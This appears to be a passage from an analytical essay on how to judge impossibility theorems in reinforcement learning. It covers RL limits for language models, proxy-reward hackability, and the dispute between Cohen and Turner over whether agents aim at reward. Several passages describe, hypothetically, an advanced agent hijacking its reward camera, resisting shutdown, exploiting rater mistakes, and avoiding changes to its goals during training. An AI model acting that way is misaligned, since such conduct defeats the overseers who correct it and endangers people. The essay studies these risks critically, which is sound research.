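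More training can also reverse early gains. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps with another algorithm, DAPO. By step 30, the model could solve 13 olympiad problems that it could not solve before training, but it could no longer solve 22 others. By step 300, it had gained only 5 problems and lost 61. Yue and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a 7-billion-parameter model. Its success rate on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training questions, while its success rate within 256 attempts fell.

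### Why training loses answers

The penalised objective doesn't explain these losses. At its optimum for a single question, every correct answer is at least as likely as before, so the chance of success can't fall for any number of attempts. The first version of *The Invisible Leash* argued that the optimum would typically lower success over many attempts, but a later version proves that it can't.

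The losses must therefore come from the way training approximates the optimum, or from leaving out the penalty. A model learns from a limited number of samples, and its parameters are shared between questions, so an update that helps with one question can make another harder. Yue and colleagues tried several changes to a 7-billion-parameter model:

- Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.
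- Making the trained model's answers as varied as the base model's did not close the gap.
- A small KL penalty left success on the first attempt about the same and made success within 128 attempts much worse.

The last result is surprising if one expects a penalty for moving away from the base model to preserve its abilities. It comes from one model and one penalty size, and Wu and colleagues say that further controlled experiments are needed to determine which parts of training cause gains and losses.

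Training on solutions from another source can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained by distillation, in which it learned to imitate the long written solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues report a similar contrast between supervised training, in which a model imitates given solutions, and reinforcement learning from the same starting point. On Minerva, the starting model solved 63% of questions within 256 attempts, the supervised model 67% and the reinforcement learner 55%. The zero-probability theorem doesn't apply to imitation, because the solutions need not come from the model being trained.

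### Partial credit and easier questions

A graded reward can guide a model towards an answer it would almost never find by chance. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, as in the combination lock. A 0/1 checker would almost never give a reward, but a checker that gave credit for each correct step would reward the first step half the time, and training could then move on to the later steps. If the model gave any correct step a probability of exactly zero, it still could not reach the solution unless updates to other answers raised that probability.

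*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) tested partial credit for programs written in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that code meets its specification. The model earned some reward if its program compiled and more if the tools could verify it. Before training, its average reward on the validation problems was only 0.022. Training quickly raised the reward, but performance on training and validation problems later diverged. The paper concludes that partial credit gives a usable signal, but that a higher reward doesn't by itself show that the model has become better at writing verified programs.

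Changing the training problems can help even when the checker gives only 0 or 1. If a problem requires a model to apply one skill six times, and each application succeeds 10% of the time, the model solves the problem once in a million attempts. On problems that require the skill only once, it succeeds once in ten attempts, so it is often rewarded. If this practice raises its reliability to 90%, and the skill carries over, the model will solve the six-step problem 53% of the time without ever having been rewarded for solving one. The base model already had the skill but could hardly ever apply it correctly six times in a row.

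*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The example shows how this is possible, and why a comparison based on a fixed set of training questions can't rule it out. Whether it happens in a given model depends on how well its skills carry over from easy questions to hard ones.

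### Long tasks with tools

A model that can use tools doesn't have to produce every piece of information itself. It has practically no chance of guessing a factor of a 60-digit number, but it might write a working factoring program once in a hundred attempts, run it and copy the result. The task is then no longer a bandit problem, because each command changes what the model sees next. The zero-probability theorem still applies, under its assumptions, to the commands the model writes, but not to the information the tools return. A fair comparison of the trained model with the base model would give both the same tools.

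Reliability also matters more in long tasks. If a base model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 200 steps in a row less than once in a billion attempts. A trained model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 13% of attempts. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, yet no realistic number of attempts would let the base model match it.

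Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of such interaction may partly explain why the trained models in their study showed no new abilities. Their comparisons, like those of Wu and colleagues, cover single answers from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't establish the same limit for larger models or for models trained on long tasks with tools.

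## How should a result be judged when its assumptions are disputed?

Critics of the results described so far usually accept the proofs but reject an assumption, such as real-valued rewards, an answer whose probability is exactly zero, or an observer who assumes nothing about what people want. Because every model simplifies, it is easy to show that an assumption is unrealistic, but harder to find out whether the conclusion depends on it.

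### Six checks

1. Write the theorem as an "if … then" statement that specifies its environments, agents, reward representation, success standard and order of quantifiers.
2. List the bridging premises separately. In the argument from the Archimedean trap, the theorem is sound, and the doubtful part is the premise that an agent can't attempt a task which its own reward doesn't measure.
3. Change one assumption, keep the others, and see whether the conclusion survives. Changing several at once doesn't show which of them mattered.
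4. Rewrite the reward in a form that ought to be equivalent. If subtracting a constant from every reward turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it, the result depends on how the model treats the end of the interaction.
5. Ask for an approximate version that gives the size of the loss. "No agent is optimal" is compatible with losing a millionth of the reward and with losing all of it.
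6. Look for a working system that the conclusion would forbid. It would show that at least one bridging premise is false of that system.

### Proxy rewards that can't mislead

Designers often train an agent on a proxy, a reward that stands in for the one they care about. In one racing game, for example, a boat went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), ask when such failures are impossible. They call a proxy and a true reward *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the expected return on one and lowers it on the other. A pair is automatically unhackable if one of the rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, or if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies alike.

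In the main example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, while the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom only. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, it has eight policies, and the proxy is safe because a policy with a higher proxy return cleans at least one more of the attic and bedroom. That makes up for the lost reward if the robot stops cleaning the kitchen.

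Now change one assumption and let the robot choose at random.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the kitchen and nothing else | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the attic half the time and nothing else | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving from the first policy to the second improves the proxy return but halves the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stationary (memoryless) policies, including randomised ones, every pair of reward functions is hackable in this way unless the pair is trivial or equivalent.

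We can see why by treating the robot's policy as a point in a cube, with its three cleaning probabilities as coordinates. Each return changes at a constant rate as a probability changes, and from a point inside the cube the policy can move a little in any direction. Unless the two rewards value the rooms in the same proportions, some small move raises one return and lowers the other. For example, cleaning the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often adds 0.1 to the proxy return and subtracts 0.1 from the true return. The general proof applies the same reasoning to the discounted counts behind Abel and colleagues' linear programs. Returns are also linear in these counts, and the stationary policies allow small moves in every direction that the environment allows.

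Considering only policies with close to the best proxy return doesn't help, because small changes in policy are possible among those too. A robot that cleans the attic 95% of the time and the other rooms always has a proxy return of 1.95 and a true return of 2.95. If it instead always cleans the attic but cleans the kitchen only half the time, the proxy return rises to 2 and the true return falls to 2.5. Almost deterministic policies also allow such small changes.

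With finitely many policies, there are gaps between the points. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, provided that at least two of the policies differ in their counts. They gradually change the true reward into one that reverses some of its preferences, and stop when a preference first becomes a tie, which must happen before it can reverse. For the robot, this can mean lowering the kitchen's reward from 1 to 0, which gives the proxy in the example. No strict preference reverses until the reward drops below 0.

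Such a proxy exists, but one that looks sensible may not qualify. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns them equal value is safe over the eight deterministic policies. If the last room is worth 3, the same proxy fails, because it gives more reward for cleaning the first two rooms (worth 2.5) than for cleaning only the last one (worth 3).

The theorem about all stationary policies does not measure how much true return is lost. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, an improvement in the proxy return can lower the true return by almost 1, the kitchen's whole value. If the kitchen were worth 0.01, the pair would still count as hackable, but an improvement in the proxy return could lower the true return only by less than 0.01. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only disagreements above some threshold, but leave that version to future work. They also point out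 that their definition treats the proxy and true rewards symmetrically. A robot that learns to wash dishes gives up policies that would have solved climate change, which makes the pair hackable but hardly counts against the proxy.

Their practical conclusions go further than the theorem. They write that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised. The second half of this claim depends on training being likely to pass through pairs of policies where the loss is serious. They concede that hackable rewards are far from guaranteed to be hacked and that developers have so far usually managed to avoid hacking. In an experiment they cite by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, training on hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Nearly any such proxy is hackable under the theorem, so the theorem can't explain why hacking occurred in those five settings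 and not the other four.

### Robustness and no-go theorems

Philosophers of science use the term "robustness analysis" for varying a model's assumptions. The ecologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that every model of a population distorts something, so biologists should build several models with different distortions and trust the results that all of them produce. Michael Weisberg added in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that modellers should then look for the structure these models share, since it is probably what produces the result.

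The theorem about proxies holds in every finite MDP, with or without discounting, and for nearly optimal as well as arbitrary policies. It fails for finite sets of policies. In the cases where it holds, returns are linear and policies can change slightly in every direction. A developer can check for both features. A neural network that outputs action probabilities changes in small steps during training, but it shares parameters between states, so it may not be able to move in every direction. Skalse and colleagues show by example that some infinite sets of policies with restricted directions allow a safe proxy and others don't.

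Models may agree only because they all share a false assumption, which limits the value of their agreement as evidence. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised this objection to Levins in 1993. Every environment in the theorem about proxies is a finite MDP with a Markov reward, so varying the environment within that class can't show what happens outside it.

No-go theorems in physics show how researchers can share an assumption without noticing it and later replace it. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under their assumptions, the symmetries of space and time could be combined with the internal symmetries of particles only in a trivial way. One assumption was about the type of algebra that describes symmetries. In the 1970s physicists used a more general type and arrived at supersymmetry, which combines the two nontrivially. Radin Dardashti (2021), in *No-go theorems: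 What are they good for?*, argues that scientists have often been wrong to treat such theorems as a reason to give up the goal. A no-go theorem involves a goal, some assumptions about the world and a mathematical framework, and scientists can revise any of the three.

On this reading, the list of assumptions is the most useful part of an impossibility result, because it shows what might be changed to avoid the conclusion. For reinforcement learning, the mathematical framework includes the reward representation. However, a change that works mathematically may still lack empirical support. Supersymmetry, for example, is consistent, but no experiment has found the particles it predicts.

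### The magic box

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) make the much more disputed argument that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of the process that delivers its reward, with catastrophic consequences. Cohen and Hutter's short account in The Decoder starts from a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The box removes the usual worry that the designer has chosen the wrong goal.

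So far, the reward has always equalled both the number on the box and the number that the camera sees. The agent can test which of the two determines the reward by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If it does, the reward will match the number on the paper. From then on, the agent's best plan is to make sure that the camera always sees a 1. More energy can always further reduce the risk that asteroids or humans will interfere with this plan, so the agent would compete with people for all the energy there is.

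In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discusses the argument's six numbered assumptions one by one and agrees that several fail for some agents.

1. *A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person.* The objection is that trained agents may not think about reward at all. Cohen replies with an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first rounds working out what earns reward in the new game.
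2. *It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.* Cohen has himself designed an exception, a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome among the models it finds plausible. Some of these models predict disaster for anything very unusual, so the agent avoids it. His reply is that ordinary progress in the field will tend to produce rational planners unless developers deliberately build something else.
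3. *It has no large built-in bias towards the box hypothesis over the camera hypothesis.* A chess program would have such a bias, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about a planet with a computer on it. Cohen accepts this, but argues that an agent with a detailed model of the real world needs little extra to describe the camera.
4. *Testing the two hypotheses costs little.* This fails for a myopic agent, which cares only about the next few rewards. Cohen recommends such agents, but expects that developers will also want agents that plan far ahead.
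5. *With enough available actions, gaining control of the reward is probably possible.* The interviewers object that many groups have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen thinks that physical isolation could make it impossible. A myopic agent would be sealed in with its operator, could only display text, and would care only about rewards received before the operator left.
6. *A sufficiently advanced agent probably beats a weaker one in any contest that it can win.* Other advanced agents might stand in its way. Cohen replies that they would have the same motive to secure their own rewards, so they would have reason to accept a deal that leaves people out.

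The interviewers also ask why the agent wouldn't just overwrite the memory cell that stores its reward, which seems easier than taking over the world. Cohen answers that people would notice and switch the agent off, so it would also have to secure the computer.

To remedy the bias in assumption 3, they suggest that designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and press a button to signal that these rewards don't count. But the agent could then believe that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button. That hypothesis is a little more complicated than the earlier one and still fits the data. Cohen would like others to study whether enough such complications could rule it out in practice.

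### Applying the checks

The six assumptions contain words like "likely" and "probably", so the conclusion is less certain than any one of them. If each had a probability of 0.9 and they were independent, the probability that all six hold would be 0.53. They are probably not independent, since an agent that forms good hypotheses is also more likely to plan well, which would make the probability higher. If an assumption is false, this argument fails, but the same outcome might still happen for other reasons.

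Changing one assumption at a time shows that the third and fourth assumptions depend on each other. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.5 per step, a test reduces its total reward by 1, and control of the camera would raise every later reward to 1 if the camera hypothesis is true. With N steps left and a probability of q for that hypothesis, testing is worthwhile if 0.5 × q × N is more than 1. An agent with ten steps left should therefore test only if q is above 0.2, while one with a million steps left should test if q is above two in a million. A bias that stops an agent from testing when it has few steps left may not stop it when it has many.

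The result also depends on the reward representation. The agent protects its camera because being switched off would end a stream of positive rewards. As with AIμ and death, this motive would reverse if all rewards were moved into the range from −1 to 0 and being switched off still counted as 0. The agent would then have no reason to defend the camera.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) goes further and changes the agent's objective. The agent treats the reward signal as evidence about a utility function and tries to maximise that function. A constraint on its actions, defined in terms of its beliefs, removes the incentive to tamper with the signal without requiring the designer to list the forbidden actions. This shows that an agent can learn from a reward signal without being motivated to seize it, although the change of objective means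 that this isn't an equivalent representation.

The argument does not seem to hold in a weaker form for less advanced agents. When the interviewers ask whether somewhat less advanced agents might cause smaller disasters, Cohen doubts it, because people would switch off an agent that misbehaved without gaining control. The conclusion therefore applies only above some level of capability, and nobody knows what that level is. Cohen considers it extremely unlikely that agents above that level are impossible to build in practice, though he allows that they might take another 80 years.

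Existing systems aren't counterexamples to the argument. Programs that play chess and Go better than any person have not tried to take over their scoring, but they operate in very small environments, where Cohen expects assumption 3 to fail. A test of the argument would need an agent with a detailed model of the real world, a long horizon, and a reward it keeps receiving while it acts.

### Do trained agents aim at reward?

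Some agents are built in a way that leads them to tamper with their own reward signal, which is known as wireheading. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, including a grid world where one tile lets the agent rewire its own sensors. After that, the agent reads every reward as the largest number the program can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. Going to this tile is "almost by definition" the rational choice for an agent that plans to maximise reward.

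Most agents are trained by an algorithm that adjusts their parameters after the reward arrives, and are not programmed to plan for reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people have confused being trained by reward with planning for it. In his example, someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to want it pressed, because no thoughts about the button led to its earlier rewards. Expecting it to want the button pressed is no more justified than expecting it to pursue blue walls because the bin stood in a blue room. A robot that cares about tidying might avoid the button, since pressing it would change what it cares about.

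Certain learning algorithms provably converge to a policy that is optimal for the reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent would do. If they applied to people, a person would have to end up addicted to any sufficiently rewarding drug, however far away it is. He accepts that AIXI maximises reward, but doubts that any system people train is on the way to becoming AIXI. In 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the environment.

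In Hear This Idea, Cohen replies that an agent that learns new games quickly has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can interfere with that observation whether or not anyone calls it reward. He also thinks it implausible that an agent could collect far more reward than any person unless it were trying to. In Cohen's terms, Turner's robot is certain that reward comes from tidying, so the dispute is about whether training would produce that certainty.

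The discussion below *Reward is not the optimization target* comes closer to the point on which the disagreement depends. Paul Christiano argues that a policy of doing whatever leads to reward will tend to outperform a policy of completing the task, so training should select it. Suppose a person who rates the agent's work makes a predictable mistake in one case out of a hundred. An agent that always completes the task properly earns full reward 99% of the time, while one that anticipates the rater's mistakes earns it every time. If completing the task properly always earned full reward, training would not favor either agent. Lukas Finnveden adds that small differences between reward and task are almost always present when people supply the reward.

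Steven Byrnes answers that higher reward isn't the only thing that shapes a policy, and that an agent may never try the behaviour that would earn it. If early rewards made the agent care about the task, and it understands how training works, it might deliberately avoid situations that would change its goals. Whether trained agents come to aim at reward thus depends on how often the reward differs from the task during training and how much the agent explores the cases where it does.

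Both sides also appeal to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people don't make that their goal. Turner takes this to show that selecting for something need not produce agents that pursue it. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can act only on situations that actually occur. People haven't had time to adapt to sperm banks, for example, whereas a training program can test a policy on imagined situations before they arise.

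Recent experiments do not fit either position neatly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) separates wireheading, where an agent interferes with how its reward is measured, from other reward hacking, where the measurement works as designed but captures the goal poorly. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested for wireheading with PPO, one of the policy-gradient methods that Turner had in mind. Its agents received a signal modelled on the satisfaction of a bodily need. They could also relieve this need directly, and the total they could gain from the signal was capped. In both tasks, the agents relieved the need and left the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal in every setting the researchers checked. They did worse than agents without the signal.

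The experiment is evidence against the premise that trained agents maximise their return, since an agent that did so would have solved these tasks. It also counts against the view that wireheading was never likely. Turner's mechanism can explain the result, because relieving the need is rewarded early in training and then becomes a habit, and he advises keeping the button away from an agent until it understands what pressing it would do. But his reassuring conclusion then holds only for agents that don't come across the button too soon. The experiment covers only two tasks and one algorithm, so it is weak evidence about agents that model the world well enough to plan around their designers.

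### Who has to show what

A result is irrelevant to a system if its proof needs a disputed assumption that is false of that system and no approximate version of the result applies to the system. For this reason, the theorem about answers with probability zero is irrelevant to language models that give every answer a positive probability, and the argument about the magic box is irrelevant to a chess program.

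More often, the dispute narrows the result's scope. If Turner is right about policy-gradient training, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument no longer covers all of advanced reinforcement learning, but it still applies to agents that are programmed to plan for reward, and perhaps to agents that must keep learning what earns it.

If a critic has only pointed out that an assumption is unrealistic, the conclusion may still hold. The bandit theorem assumes random noise of a fixed size, and real payouts are less regular, but this doesn't mean that real gamblers can learn without losing anything. The critic needs to provide an alternative model in which the assumption is different and the conclusion fails. The finite sets of policies provide such a model for proxy rewards, and Cohen's pessimistic agent provides one for his own second assumption. Someone who rejects the planner-reward result because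 the intended explanation might be the simplest one has a harder task, since they would also need a way to recognise that explanation.

What a critic has to show also depends on what the critic claims. To show that convergence theorems don't prove that agents will seek reward, Turner only has to identify a condition of those theorems that real agents don't meet. His further claim, that agents will mainly value things like tidy rooms, is a prediction about training and needs its own evidence. He describes a mechanism for it, but his description doesn't establish how strong the mechanism is compared with the selection that Christiano describes.

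### Early warning or false alarm

Defenders of idealised theorems value them because they can expose a failure before anyone builds a system that could exhibit it. Experimental evidence would come too late if the first clear result were a catastrophe. Skalse and colleagues add that improvements in training often change behaviour suddenly, so a proxy that has worked so far may stop working. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter ask researchers to design agents that violate their assumptions, and suggest that governments might ban agents that operate among people and use extensive computation to plan over the long term. Myopic agents, pessimistic agents and sealed rooms each come from denying one of the listed assumptions. Dardashti thinks people should use no-go theorems in this way.

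Turner considers this kind of reasoning a distraction because, if trained agents don't maximise their reward, researchers should study how rewards shape what happens inside an agent instead of searching for a reward that would be safe to maximise. The distraction is dangerous as well as wasteful, because a developer who expects a perfect maximiser may look for elaborate plots and overlook a habit that formed in the first hour of training. The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* failed in a way that an analysis of optimal behaviour would have missed.

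How seriously to take a warning depends on whether the system has the features the proof relies on, and on how burdensome the precaution would be. A ban on long-term planning would be a heavy restriction, and the case for it depends on all six assumptions. Keeping an agent away from the machinery that produces its reward is a much lighter restriction, and the rival accounts agree on it. Cohen would use a sealed room, and Turner would keep the button out of reach. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a small penalty for relieving the need was enough to make the agents return to the task.
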